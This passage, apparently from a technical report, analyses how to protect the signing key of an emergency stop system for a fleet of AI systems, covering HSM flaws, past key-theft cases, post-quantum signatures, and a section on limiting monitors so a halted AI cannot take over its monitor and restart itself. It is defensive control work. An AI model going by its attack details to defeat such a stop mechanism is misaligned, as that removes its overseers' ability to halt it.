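Other flaws affect the box around the module. In 2025, penetration testers attacked Entrust's nShield network HSMs through a USB port on the front panel. Intruder's *HSM vulnerabilities*, a list of public vulnerability records, includes a way to get past the tamper label and open the chassis without leaving evidence. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59694* (2025) adds that an attacker with physical access could permanently alter the firmware of the board that manages the chassis. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) says the testers never reached the HSM card inside or its keys. Even if the keys stay secret, whoever controls the box could presumably discard a request to sign a stop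 command, because every request passes through the box on its way to the card.

The client library, which runs on the host and translates requests for the module, also has flaws. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, records a memory overflow in openCryptoki, a PKCS#11 library for Linux and AIX. An attacker who exploits it gains at most control of the host process, which a careful operator already treats as hostile. Ordinary bugs may matter more here. HashiCorp's *AWS CloudHSM Client SDK 5.15.0 Bug* describes a version that failed to clean up after disconnecting, which eventually caused the service to throttle new sessions. AWS also lists a default client certificate that expired on January 31, 2026. A host that signs a few times a year could first encounter either problem during an emergency, which is another reason for monthly drills.

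### ROCA: weak keys from certified chips

Firmware can also fail without an attacker sending it anything. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, described a flaw in the way Infineon's chips generated RSA keys. (Roche later found EUCLEAK in code from the same company.)

RSA is secure only if nobody can guess the two primes behind the public key. To save time, Infineon's code built its primes in a special form:

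p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of many small primes, and k and a are random. The formula leaves far fewer possibilities than it seems to. Take a toy version with M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Dividing 65537 by 210 leaves 17, so every prime of this form leaves a remainder that is a power of 17, again modulo 210. There are only 12 such remainders, while an ordinary large prime can leave any of 48.

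If two primes both leave one of those 12 remainders, so does their product. Anyone can therefore test a public key by dividing it by M and checking the remainder. The toy test would flag a quarter of ordinary keys by chance, but with the real, enormous M it flags practically none. An attacker uses the same pattern to narrow the search for a prime, then recovers the whole prime from partial information using a method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith.

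Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing, and a 1,024-bit key $40 to $80. The attacker needs only the public key. The researchers noticed the pattern in the statistics of a large number of keys generated on smart cards, without taking a chip apart.

Researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be 100 to 1,000 times higher. Ars Technica's *Crippling crypto weakness opens millions of smartcards to cloning* (2017) reported that 750,000 Estonian electronic identity cards were vulnerable, along with several models of TPM. Microsoft, Google and others released updates, but these do not repair existing keys. The owner has to generate a new key and replace the old public key everywhere it is used.

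The affected products were mostly smart cards, tokens and TPMs, and the HSM maker Utimaco declared its own modules unaffected. The flaw would still be serious in a stop key, because the operator gives the public key to 10,000 verifiers, and anyone who obtained it from one of them could calculate the private key on their own computer. The HSM would have no record of this, and an operator with hardwired verifiers couldn't replace the key. Nemec and colleagues published a free test, and it makes sense to run it before distributing any RSA stop key.

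### What the certificates test

The ROCA chips had certificates under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, so it is worth asking what these certificates mean.

For FIPS 140-3, a laboratory checks a module against a list of requirements: its approved algorithms must give correct answers, it must separate its roles and test itself at start-up, and it must meet the physical rules for its level. According to Encryption Consulting, changes from the older standard include updated firmware requirements and tests at the higher levels for attacks that only take measurements.

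Common Criteria is an international scheme in which the maker specifies what a product protects and against whom, and a laboratory checks these claims to a chosen depth, the evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7. A higher level means more thorough checking of claims that may still be narrow. *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability* (Surdhar, 2019) explains that the firmware's EAL4+ evaluation included outside vulnerability testing and a review of how the company develops and manufactures its products. The ROCA chips had reached EAL5+.

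A laboratory can therefore find firmware bugs, but a certificate doesn't show that the firmware is free of them. Bédrune and Campana concluded that certification schemes pay too little attention to software attacks. The card they studied didn't check padding properly when verifying RSA signatures, a function central to FIPS testing, so an attacker could forge signatures that the card would accept. A free set of test cases exposed the error automatically. An HSM with this flaw could still sign stop commands correctly, but it couldn't be relied on to verify signed approvals.

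Neither scheme examines how the operator has configured the module, and neither certifies that it will be running when a stop is needed.

### Patches and certificates

A FIPS certificate applies to particular firmware versions. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* advises buyers to check that the certificate covers the exact version they run, because a certificate for the product family is not enough. Installing a security patch changes the version, so a patched module may be safer but no longer match the version the laboratory tested.

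Getting the new version certified can take a long time. The laboratory tests it first, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) lists 233 modules at that stage in June 2026, including one that had been there since August 2024. The laboratory's report then joins a queue at NIST, the US standards agency, where reviewers take up reports as resources become available, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one Intel network module spent 341 days at NIST, 250 of them waiting for the review to begin, though this is a single case and the module isn't an HSM.

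IBM fixed the flaws in its March 10, 2025 bulletin with version 7.5.52. On February 4, 2026, it listed that version as vulnerable to the 9.8-rated flaw. If certifying 7.5.52 had taken 341 days from the March bulletin, the certificate would have arrived on February 14, 2026, ten days after the warning.

Certification of new firmware varies by manufacturer. Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.9 Release Notes* (2026) directs customers who need certified firmware to the older 13.6 line. Thales Trusted Cyber Technologies' *Luna T-Series Hardware Security Module 7.15.1 Firmware Patch Release Announcement* (2026) presented its August patch as the newest validated version, so patched firmware can also be certified.

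An operator of a stop key should probably install a fix for a serious security flaw without waiting for the updated firmware to be certified, unless a contract or regulation forbids it. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require operators to wait. Updating one site at a time and running a drill after each update would limit the damage from a faulty patch.

Many HSMs have recently lost their active certificates without any change to the hardware. NIST scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to its Historical List after September 21, 2026. *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* (Allison) explains that the modules keep working, but federal agencies should not include them in new purchases. FIPS 140-3 certificates also expire, and *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (Gervis, 2025) gives their term as five years. A buyer in December 2026 should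 ask for a 140-3 certificate and also ask how quickly the manufacturer has patched past flaws, which seems at least as informative as the certificate.

### HSMs from different vendors

If the example operator's three HSMs are the same model, one firmware flaw affects all of them. Buying from three vendors reduces that risk. After the 2019 study, Surdhar, writing for Entrust, listed reasons why the company's HSMs were not vulnerable: they block downgrades to firmware versions with known flaws, isolate customers' programs, and keep the PKCS#11 library on the host. Entrust was defending its own product, but these design differences are real.

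However, using three vendors also gives an attacker three sets of firmware to search for a flaw. Suppose each vendor's firmware independently has a 10% chance per year (an invented figure) of a flaw that lets an attacker take over its modules.

| Arrangement | Attacker can order a false stop | Attacker can block every stop |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 10% | 10% |
| Three vendors, any one signature is enough | 27.1% | 0.1% |
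| Three vendors, verifiers need two signatures | 2.8% | 2.8% |

If modules from three vendors each hold a key and any one signature can trigger a stop, a failed stop becomes very unlikely, but a false stop becomes nearly three times as likely as with a single vendor. Requiring two signatures from three independent keys makes both failures less likely than with a single vendor.

Real products are less independent than this. ROCA and EUCLEAK each affected many brands that used one supplier's code. Utimaco's *Security Advisories and Updates* describes a 2015 key-extraction flaw that came from PKCS#11 itself and affected every product with the relevant commands. If there is also a 2% chance of a flaw common to all three vendors, the chance of losing every signer in the second arrangement rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%.

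Mixing vendors also rules out the manufacturers' own methods for copying keys between modules, so each site should generate its own key. Staff would have to maintain three client libraries and follow three sets of advisories.

Using two vendors instead of three to save work would leave the two-signature rule vulnerable to a single firmware flaw. One vendor would supply two of the three modules, and a flaw in its firmware would let an attacker forge both required signatures or block every stop.

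## Misconfiguration and keys kept outside the module

Misconfiguration means using a sound device in a way that its guarantee does not cover. An attacker can then produce valid signatures even though the mesh, the firmware and the key attributes all work as designed. For example, buying modules from three vendors adds little protection if someone has left a copy of the stop key in a file on a server.

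An HSM protects a key only under four conditions, and real cases differ in which one failed:

- The key is in the module. The OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, long kept its release-signing key in an ordinary file.
- No usable copy exists anywhere else. Keystone, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, put the same secret key in every wallet.
- An intruder on the host can't reach the credential for using the key. Automated signing usually breaks this condition.
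- The module is locked when nobody needs it. The certificate authority DigiNotar left many of its keys active around the clock.

The theft of a Microsoft signing key in the Storm-0558 case probably involved one of the first two failures, but nobody has established which.

### Storm-0558: a signing key that got out

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. It took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, traces the break-in to a single signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's login system signs a token for each user, and the mail server accepts the token as proof of identity. With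 the key, the group could sign its own tokens.

Microsoft kept the key in what it calls a secure token signing environment, which restricts staff access and blocks email and web browsing. In their accounts, neither Microsoft nor the Board says the key was in an HSM. The Board concluded that Microsoft had "insufficiently protected" it.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) first attributed the key's theft to a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. On this theory, the signing system crashed in April 2021, staff moved the dump to an internet-connected network for debugging, and the group reached it through an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this account, saying it had never found a dump containing the key. It still thinks an operational error let the key out, but has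 no logs of the theft. The Board found that Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how or when the group got the key.

Microsoft's theory is unproven, but the company believed that a dump could have contained the key. Since a non-exportable key never enters the host's memory, the signing software probably held the key itself, at least some of the time.

The theft would have mattered less if the key had been short-lived. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but it changed these keys by hand and stopped doing so altogether that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. Staff received no alert that an old key was still active.

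A software error then made the damage much worse by letting the key, which was only for consumer accounts, also open government mailboxes. From 2022, the mail system used a shared list of consumer and business keys. Its developers assumed that a library checked which kind of key had signed a token, but the library checked only the signature.

An operator could easily make the same mistake with a stop key. Suppose engineers use a lightly guarded key for drills on a test cluster, and the production verifiers load the public keys for both the drill key and the real stop key from one list. Anyone who steals the drill key can then halt all 10,000 systems, even though the real stop key never left its module. Each verifier has to check both the signature and whether the key has authority over that verifier.

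Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on June 24, 2023, replaced its other signing keys and corrected the libraries. After that, any token signed with the old key was evidence of an attack, which helped Microsoft trace what the group had done. (Verifiers could treat a retired stop key the same way, rejecting its signatures and raising an alarm.)

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by September 2024 the company had moved its token-signing keys into HSMs and a protected part of Windows, with automatic key replacement. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) identifies the HSM service as Azure Managed HSM. Microsoft also moved the consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines, and its November 2025 progress report says it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign for business accounts. Confidential virtual machines rely on processor enclaves,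 so attacks like DDRop are relevant to them. However, they help protect the software that sends requests to the HSM, which the HSM itself can't protect.

The Board recommended keeping signing keys in isolated systems such as HSMs where feasible, but accepted that traditional HSMs may not scale to the largest cloud services. That limitation hardly matters for a stop key, which signs only a few times a year. The Board's advice to replace keys frequently, for example monthly, suits a stop key less well, because each new key has to reach 10,000 verifiers, and any verifier that does not receive it will reject a genuine stop command.

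### Keystone: one key in every device

On October 20, 2026, Keystone found that an attacker had got into its website through a flaw in a third-party data-monitoring tool. The attacker took customer records and the key that Keystone wallets use to prove they are genuine. To check a wallet, its owner scans an encrypted code on Keystone's website. The wallet decrypts the code with the key and displays the result, which the owner types into the page. A counterfeit wallet containing the stolen key would pass this check. The key is not used to hold or spend cryptocurrency, and Keystone has reported no counterfeits or thefts.

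Keystone has not said where it stored the key, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026). An HSM would not normally release a non-exportable key to someone who had broken into a website, so the attacker probably found a readable copy accessible from the web systems. Keystone writes the key into each wallet at the factory, so other copies existed.

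Keystone decided to destroy 18,835 wallets because of those factory copies. It can't put a new key into a finished wallet, because the memory for this key accepts only one write and the firmware refuses a second key. The wallets had not been sold, and Harrison (2026), in *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak*, also describes them as unshipped.

Wallets already with customers have the same problem. Keystone says a wallet delivered before October 20 is genuine if it passes the check, but one that arrived later with the old key might be counterfeit even if it passes. The first claim is hard to assess because Keystone hasn't said when the attacker first got in.

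A stop system that used one shared secret for all its verifiers would have the same weakness as Keystone's wallets. Signatures avoid that weakness. But if the stop key itself leaks and the public key is wired into the chip, the operator must either scrap the verifiers or accept the risk of false stops. Keystone faced the same choice on a smaller scale.

One way to recover from the theft of a key is to give each verifier three public keys at manufacture and let any two of the matching private keys sign an order that permanently retires the third. A thief with one key could cause false stops until the operator retired it, but couldn't retire either of the other two. This works only once, because retiring a key takes two others, and after the first retirement only one other would remain.

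### DigiNotar: a locked room and an unlocked module

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, so browsers accepted its signature as proof of a website's identity. The company kept its private keys in network HSMs in a physically secured room. A key worked only while the right PIN-protected smartcard was in the module. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report on the case by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs what happened next.

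On June 17, 2011, an intruder took over two DigiNotar web servers that were running outdated software. By July 1 the intruder had tunnelled through other machines to the network segment that held the certificate servers. The intruder experimented with the certificate software for about a week, then issued the first rogue certificate on July 10.

The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates, with names including Google, Facebook and the CIA. The intruder could choose what a certificate contained. An attacker used one of the Google certificates to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch government services and for signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and the investigators could not rule out forgeries of those as well.

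None of this required extracting a key. The intruder controlled all eight certificate servers, so the only remaining barrier was the smartcards that activated the keys. DigiNotar had no records of when its staff had inserted them, so the investigators had to infer this from logs. On six of the eight servers, the logs showed automatic signing of the list of revoked certificates, which a certificate authority issues regularly. The module can sign only with an active key, so this routine task had kept the module unlocked, and each signature meant that a key was available to the intruder too.

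The investigators could clear only one of DigiNotar's certificate authorities, CCV, which issued certificates for card payments in shops. The intruder had broken into CCV's server and installed a password-cracking tool there, but the server's logs showed no activity. DigiNotar also said the CCV smartcard had been in a vault throughout, though its word is the only evidence for this. The intruder controlled every authority's server, but could not have signed anything with CCV's key if the card was in the vault.

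Nobody could establish how many certificates the intruder had signed. The certificate software kept its logs on the compromised servers, where the intruder had deleted records. The HSMs stored their own logs briefly and erased them at every shutdown. The manufacturer recommended copying these logs to a separate server, which DigiNotar hadn't done. Since DigiNotar couldn't revoke certificates it didn't know about, it began to accept only certificates on a list of known good ones. Browser makers stopped trusting the company's certificates within days of the news, and a court declared it bankrupt on September 20.

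After a similar break-in, the example operator would need to know whether the intruder had signed any stop commands and saved them for later. If the only log was on the host, the operator would have to assume the intruder had done this and replace the stop key in all 10,000 verifiers.

A stop key could also stay unlocked for a reason similar to that for DigiNotar's keys. If it has to sign a test message every few minutes to show that the module is working, it must stay active all day. A separate key in the same module can sign these tests, so that people unlock the stop key only for monthly drills and real emergencies.

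### Unattended signing

DigiNotar's revocation lists needed signatures even when no one was at work, and most automated signing systems must also sign unattended. To do this, the software has to log in to the module by itself, so the password must be somewhere the software can read it. An attacker who takes over the software can read it too. Moving the password to a separate password server doesn't solve this, because the software then needs a credential for that server.

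In 2026, the CalyxOS developers described a new signing system for their version of Android. They moved the signing keys from files to a YubiHSM 2, and they sign by hand on a dedicated machine, connecting the HSM only when needed. They considered the usual alternative, in which a build server signs automatically, but decided against it for now. They point out that an intruder on such a server could make malicious signatures, but that an HSM would let the operator cut off access without replacing the keys.

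Manual signing still leaves a lot of power with the operator. The CalyxOS operator can't extract a key but can sign a malicious app. The team therefore forces the HSM to log every operation, copies the log to a public-style, append-only record, and uses software to check that no entry is missing. But the log contains few details, so investigating a suspicious signature would also require a saved copy of whatever the HSM signed.

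Misharov (2026), an engineer at the OpenSSL Corporation, described a system that keeps release signing automated. OpenSSL's primary key is in an Entrust nShield HSM, requires a quorum of smartcards, and is used only to certify other keys. A second key, certified by the first, signs the releases, and the release software uses it unattended from an isolated stage of the process. If an attacker misuses the second key, the cardholders can revoke it and certify a replacement while keeping the primary key.

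| | Key in a file | HSM with a stored credential | HSM that a person connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the host can copy the key | Yes | No | No |
| Intruder can get signatures | At any time, from anywhere | Until the operator cuts off access | Only while the HSM is connected |
| Operator can end the access without a new key | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signing works with nobody present | Yes | Yes | No |

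Storing the module's access credential gives up much of the module's protection, but not all of it. The remaining protection helps less with a stop key than with a code-signing key, because one signature is enough to halt everything and signed commands saved by an intruder can still work after the intruder loses access.

### Which monitors may trigger a stop

An operator may still want automation, because a monitor can react while the approvers are asleep. OpenAI's monitor, as Axios described it, leaves it to staff to pause the system. A monitor that could sign a stop command wouldn't have to wait for them, but anyone who compromised the monitor could then order a false stop.

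In a compromise based on OpenSSL's arrangement, the three-of-five quorum could keep control of a primary stop key and use it to certify a separate key for each monitor. Each certificate would specify which cluster the monitor may halt and when that authority ends. The verifiers would enforce those limits, so malware on the monitor's host couldn't change them.

Suppose the 10,000 systems form 50 clusters of 200, each with its own monitor. Each monitor raises one false alarm a year, and people take an hour to review it and restart the halted systems. If each monitor can halt only its own cluster, the false alarms cause the equivalent of one hour of fleet-wide downtime a year, compared with 50 hours if every monitor can halt the whole fleet. Restricting each monitor to its own cluster also limits the damage from a stolen credential, since the thief can keep one cluster down but can't halt the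 other 49.

A few further limits seem sensible:

- The monitor can order a halt but can't lift one. Otherwise an AI system that took over its monitor could restart itself.
- The halt lasts until a person reviews it. An automatic restart after an hour would make false alarms cheaper, but a dangerous system would only have to keep the staff busy for that hour.
- The monitor and its key are on hardware that the monitored system cannot reach.
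- No monitor can halt the machines that run other monitors.

Halting the whole fleet should still require people, but the monitor could count as one approver, so that a stop needs either three of the five human approvers or two of them and the monitor. If each person is reachable with probability 0.7 in an emergency, this raises the chance of getting enough approvals from 83.7% to 96.9%. However, an attacker who controls the monitor would then need only two corrupt approvers. If each approver has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 50 times the chance that at least three are. The change looks worthwhile if the monitor is well isolated from the host, but not if they share a network and an administrator.

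### A checklist from these cases

1. Generate the stop key inside the module, then search servers, backups and crash dumps for copies of any key it replaces. Microsoft admitted after Storm-0558 that its tools for finding stray keys had limitations.
2. Record every time someone unlocks the key, and lock the cards away afterwards. DigiNotar had no such records, and the card in the vault protected the only authority that investigators could clear.
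3. Send the module's log to a machine that the host can't alter, and compare it with the list of approved commands every day. DigiNotar had an automated test that compared issued certificates with its office records, but the test was broken. It exposed the intrusion on July 19, 2011, the day staff repaired it and nine days after the first rogue certificate.
4. Make sure that a full log or a forgotten session can't block a stop. CalyxOS found that its HSM refuses to sign when the forced log fills up, and that one signing tool left sessions open until the HSM accepted no more.
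5. Send each verifier a correctly signed command from a key with no authority over it, and confirm that the verifier refuses. Microsoft's mail system would have failed this test.
6. Before manufacturing verifiers, decide how they will stop trusting a leaked key. Keystone's wallets had no way to replace theirs.
7. Let cardholders test their cards and passphrases between emergencies. OpenSSL built a small web application for this, which also keeps a record of the tests.
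8. Give automated software its own limited key, and keep the primary key under a quorum, as OpenSSL does.

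## When the signature algorithm weakens

An HSM cannot protect a stop key if the signature algorithm becomes weak enough for an attacker to calculate the private key from the public one. The attacker could then use their own computer to sign a command to halt everything. The ROCA flaw made this possible for keys that one manufacturer's chips had generated badly. A weakness in the algorithm itself would also expose properly generated keys, so replacing the stop key with another of the same type would not help.

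In an elliptic-curve signature scheme such as ECDSA, the private key is a number d. The public key is Q = dG, the result of adding d copies of a fixed point G on the curve under a special rule for adding points. Computing Q from d is quick, but the best published general method for recovering d from Q takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, which is about 2^128 for a 256-bit curve and 2^192 for a 384-bit one.

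Hiding the public key doesn't help much, because all 10,000 of the example operator's verifiers hold it. Petersson notes that anyone with an ECDSA signature and its message can work out a short list of candidate public keys. A recording of one drill would provide both.

Signatures have one advantage over encryption. Someone who records encrypted traffic today can decrypt it after a breakthrough in 2030, but a forged stop command works only while verifiers accept the old key. An operator can therefore prevent the attack by replacing the key before forgery becomes practical. However, a verifier in firmware or silicon may accept the same public key for years.

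### What the US government and the AI companies have confirmed

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency told operators and vendors of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA (2026) disclosed in its press release that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. It warned that hardware that checks signatures may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that some may need replacing.

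The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said jointly, without naming an algorithm, that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the source on December 5. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and both companies are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so better software would not remove them, and that the US post-quantum standards are unaffected. Both are moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

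The NSA also published a technical advisory with interim advice. For roots, the keys at the top of a chain of trust, operators updating their infrastructure should use at least 3,072-bit RSA or the 384-bit curve P-384. A footnote allows 2,048-bit RSA where older equipment requires it. A stop key is a root in this sense, because verifiers trust it directly. (An operator who chooses RSA should use it only with padding, given the 2026 forgery against unpadded RSA.)

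Both are stopgaps, since a large quantum computer could break either. NIST had already published its transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. The plan identifies the quantum-vulnerable standards and the standards that products need to adopt instead. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells federal agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). None of these deadlines covers an AI company's own stop key.

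### The case that 256-bit curves are affected

Everything more specific is inference or second-hand. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. These include P-256, which many HSMs and security keys use, and Ed25519. His main evidence is a list of algorithms that the NSA wants operators to look for, which includes Ed25519's family and every curve used for ECDSA except P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would need a large quantum computer, and nobody has announced one.

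Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, interprets the list the same way. He later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He stresses that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack a working system.

But the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so he would expect them in this advisory with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026) writes in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm per family, so leaving out Ed25519 does not mean it is insecure.

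Others think RSA may be affected too. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the browser maker Mozilla understands there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely used system, but has not been given the discovery. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027, though Google's announcement does not mention the discoveries.

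256-bit curves seem more likely than not to have lost some of their strength, but whether an attack is practical depends on how much. Petersson cites a guess from one outside analysis that an attack might take between 2^64 and 2^85 steps, which he labels as speculation. If a graphics chip manages a billion steps a second, a thousand chips would finish 2^64 steps in about seven months, but 2^85 would take them over a million years.

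The official reassurance is also less comforting for a stop key than for most keys. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" could describe an attack so expensive that few organisations can run it. Running such an attack for seven months to impersonate one small website would make little sense, but a government or a criminal group might well think it worthwhile for a stop key that controls 10,000 systems. An operator whose stop key uses P-256 or Ed25519 should therefore replace it now, before it is known who is right about the list.

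### Three kinds of replacement

Post-quantum signatures are larger than current ones. The sizes below are in bytes, for common settings.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | 64 | 64 | The suspected new attack, or a quantum computer |
| RSA, 3,072-bit | about 390 | 384 | A quantum computer |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | Advances against newer mathematics, or bugs in new software |
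| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | A computing error during signing |
| LMS, 1,024 signatures | 56 | 1,452 | Using part of the key twice, or losing it |
| XMSS, 1,024 signatures | 64 | 2,500 | The same as LMS |

These sizes are manageable for a message sent a few times a year. Sending an SLH-DSA signature to all 10,000 verifiers takes about 79 megabytes in total. Size matters more inside a chip, where a hardwired 32-byte key takes up little space. The last three schemes need only a hash function to verify a signature, whereas ML-DSA needs a good deal of extra arithmetic.

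ML-DSA has the best HSM support. The large manufacturers have added it to recent firmware, and version 3.2 of PKCS#11 defines standard commands for both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Support for LMS and XMSS varies more between products, so a buyer should check the firmware version. National security systems are limited to the NSA's current suite, which allows ML-DSA for general use and LMS or XMSS for signing firmware, but not SLH-DSA.

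### ML-DSA: the mathematics and the software

ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers have studied these problems for less time than RSA or elliptic curves, and Schneier's first reaction to the NSA's warning was that newer algorithms should be more vulnerable to AI than older ones.

Some evidence supports his concern. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack on mathematics that underlies ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, concluded that the attack does not break ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve but still advised continuing with the migration. According to The Hacker News's summary of the panel's assessment, the attack would need far more computing power than known methods, which are already impractical. Otto reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat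 less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Valsorda finds the result mildly reassuring because it suggests that the AI companies have been attacking ML-DSA and this is the best they have found.

Software bugs may be the nearer danger. ML-DSA hides its secret numbers behind random ones. In simplified form, a signature contains z = cs + y, where s is secret, c is a public number that depends on the message, and y is a fresh secret number. The official code submitted to NIST in 2017 for an early version used each random number for two neighbouring values:

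- z₁ = cs₁ + y
- z₂ = cs₂ + y

Subtracting one from the other removes y. If c = 5, s₁ = 2, s₂ = −1 and y = 40, the signature contains 50 and 35. Their difference is 15, and dividing by 5 shows that s₁ and s₂ differ by 3. In the real scheme, one signature gives 128 such equations for every 256 unknowns, so two signatures should give enough equations to solve for all 256.

In *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (June 2026), Bernstein showed that a small mistake can put the same flaw into current ML-DSA software. Given a public key and two signatures, his demonstration needed one second on a laptop before it could forge signatures on any message. The flawed software worked normally with other ML-DSA software and passed typical tests. By then, researchers had announced at least four vulnerabilities in software for ML-DSA and its predecessors, two of them in a library advertised as formally verified.

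If an HSM's firmware had this bug, the signatures from two drills would reveal the stop key. A manufacturer or buyer can test for it by loading a throwaway key into the module and into an independent ML-DSA implementation in software, turning off ML-DSA's optional randomness in both, and signing the same messages. The signatures should match byte for byte.

Bernstein also mentions a library whose signatures occasionally did not conform to the standard. If a stop command carried such a signature, verifiers might reject it during an emergency. The host should check each signature before sending it and request another if the check fails.

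### Stateful schemes and the ban on export

LMS and XMSS are conservative signature schemes because their security depends only on a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Each key pair contains many one-time keys, and the signer must keep a record, called the state, of which ones it has used.

A toy one-time key that signs a number from 0 to 15 shows why the state matters. The signer picks two secrets, a and b, hashes each 15 times, and publishes the results. To sign the number 9, the signer reveals a hashed 9 times and b hashed 15 − 9 = 6 times. The verifier hashes the first value 6 more times and the second 9 more times, then checks that both match the published values.

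An attacker who wants to change the 9 to an 11 can hash the first value twice more. But the second value would then need to be b hashed only 4 times, and the attacker can't reverse the hash to get there from 6.

If the signer uses the same one-time key again to sign 13, the signature reveals b hashed only twice. The attacker can combine this with a hashed 9 times, from the first signature, to sign 10, 11 or 12 as well. Real schemes split a message digest into dozens of such numbers, so the attacker has to try many versions of a message to find one whose numbers they can all sign. That search is far easier than breaking the scheme and gets easier with each reuse.

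Ordinary backups cause this kind of reuse. If the example operator restores a module from Monday's backup on Thursday, the module loses its record of the one-time keys it used in between and uses them again. Three HSMs with copies of the same key would all start with the first one-time key.

NIST's standard for stateful hash-based signatures, SP 800-208, requires hardware modules that never export the private key, even in encrypted form. This rules out encrypted backups and the manufacturers' usual replication between modules. If a tamper sensor trips and the module erases the key, nobody can restore it.

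The operator can still use several modules. Each site could generate its own key, and the verifiers would trust all three. SP 800-208 also describes an arrangement in which a top-level module signs the public keys of several lower-level modules. Verifiers then store a single public key, and any of the modules can sign a stop command. If the top-level module fails, the lower ones keep working until they run out of one-time keys.

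A key can run out of signatures. One with 1,024 signatures lasts 85 years at one drill a month, but an attacker on the host who requests one signature a second would use it up in 17 minutes, and the emergency stop would then fail. A key with about a million signatures would last 12 days under the same attack, and each signature would be only 320 bytes longer. The operator should choose the larger key and set the module to limit the signing rate.

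### SLH-DSA and the Rowhammer attack

SLH-DSA is also built from hashes, but the signer doesn't need to keep a record between signatures. It picks from so many internal keys that harmful reuse is extremely unlikely. The operator can therefore copy and restore the key normally, which makes SLH-DSA attractive for a stop key, though signing is slow.

A memory error can bring back the reuse problem. In SLH-DSA, one-time keys in upper trees sign the roots of lower trees. The signer recalculates each root whenever it is needed and gets the same result, so each of these keys signs only one value. If a bit flips during the calculation, the root changes and the same one-time key signs a second value.

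Rowhammer deliberately flips bits in a memory chip by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows. In 2025, researchers used it in an attack called SLasH-DSA to forge signatures from the widely used OpenSSL library on ordinary computers. At the highest security level, the attack took eight hours of hammering and less than a minute of calculation. The attacker only needed to run a program on the same machine.

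This attack does not carry over directly to an HSM, because malware on the host cannot hammer the module's separate memory. An attacker might still get in through a module that runs customers' own programs, and someone with physical access could try to cause similar errors by disturbing the power supply. A buyer can ask whether the firmware repeats the calculation and compares the results before releasing a signature. The attack is a serious concern for an operator who keeps a spare SLH-DSA stop key in software on a server.

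### Requiring two signatures or accepting either

Since either algorithm might fail, Bernstein recommends signing everything with both an elliptic-curve algorithm and a post-quantum one, and having verifiers check both signatures, so that an attacker has to break both algorithms. He estimates that even years after the first quantum attack, far fewer double-signing keys will be breakable than keys that rely on ML-DSA alone.

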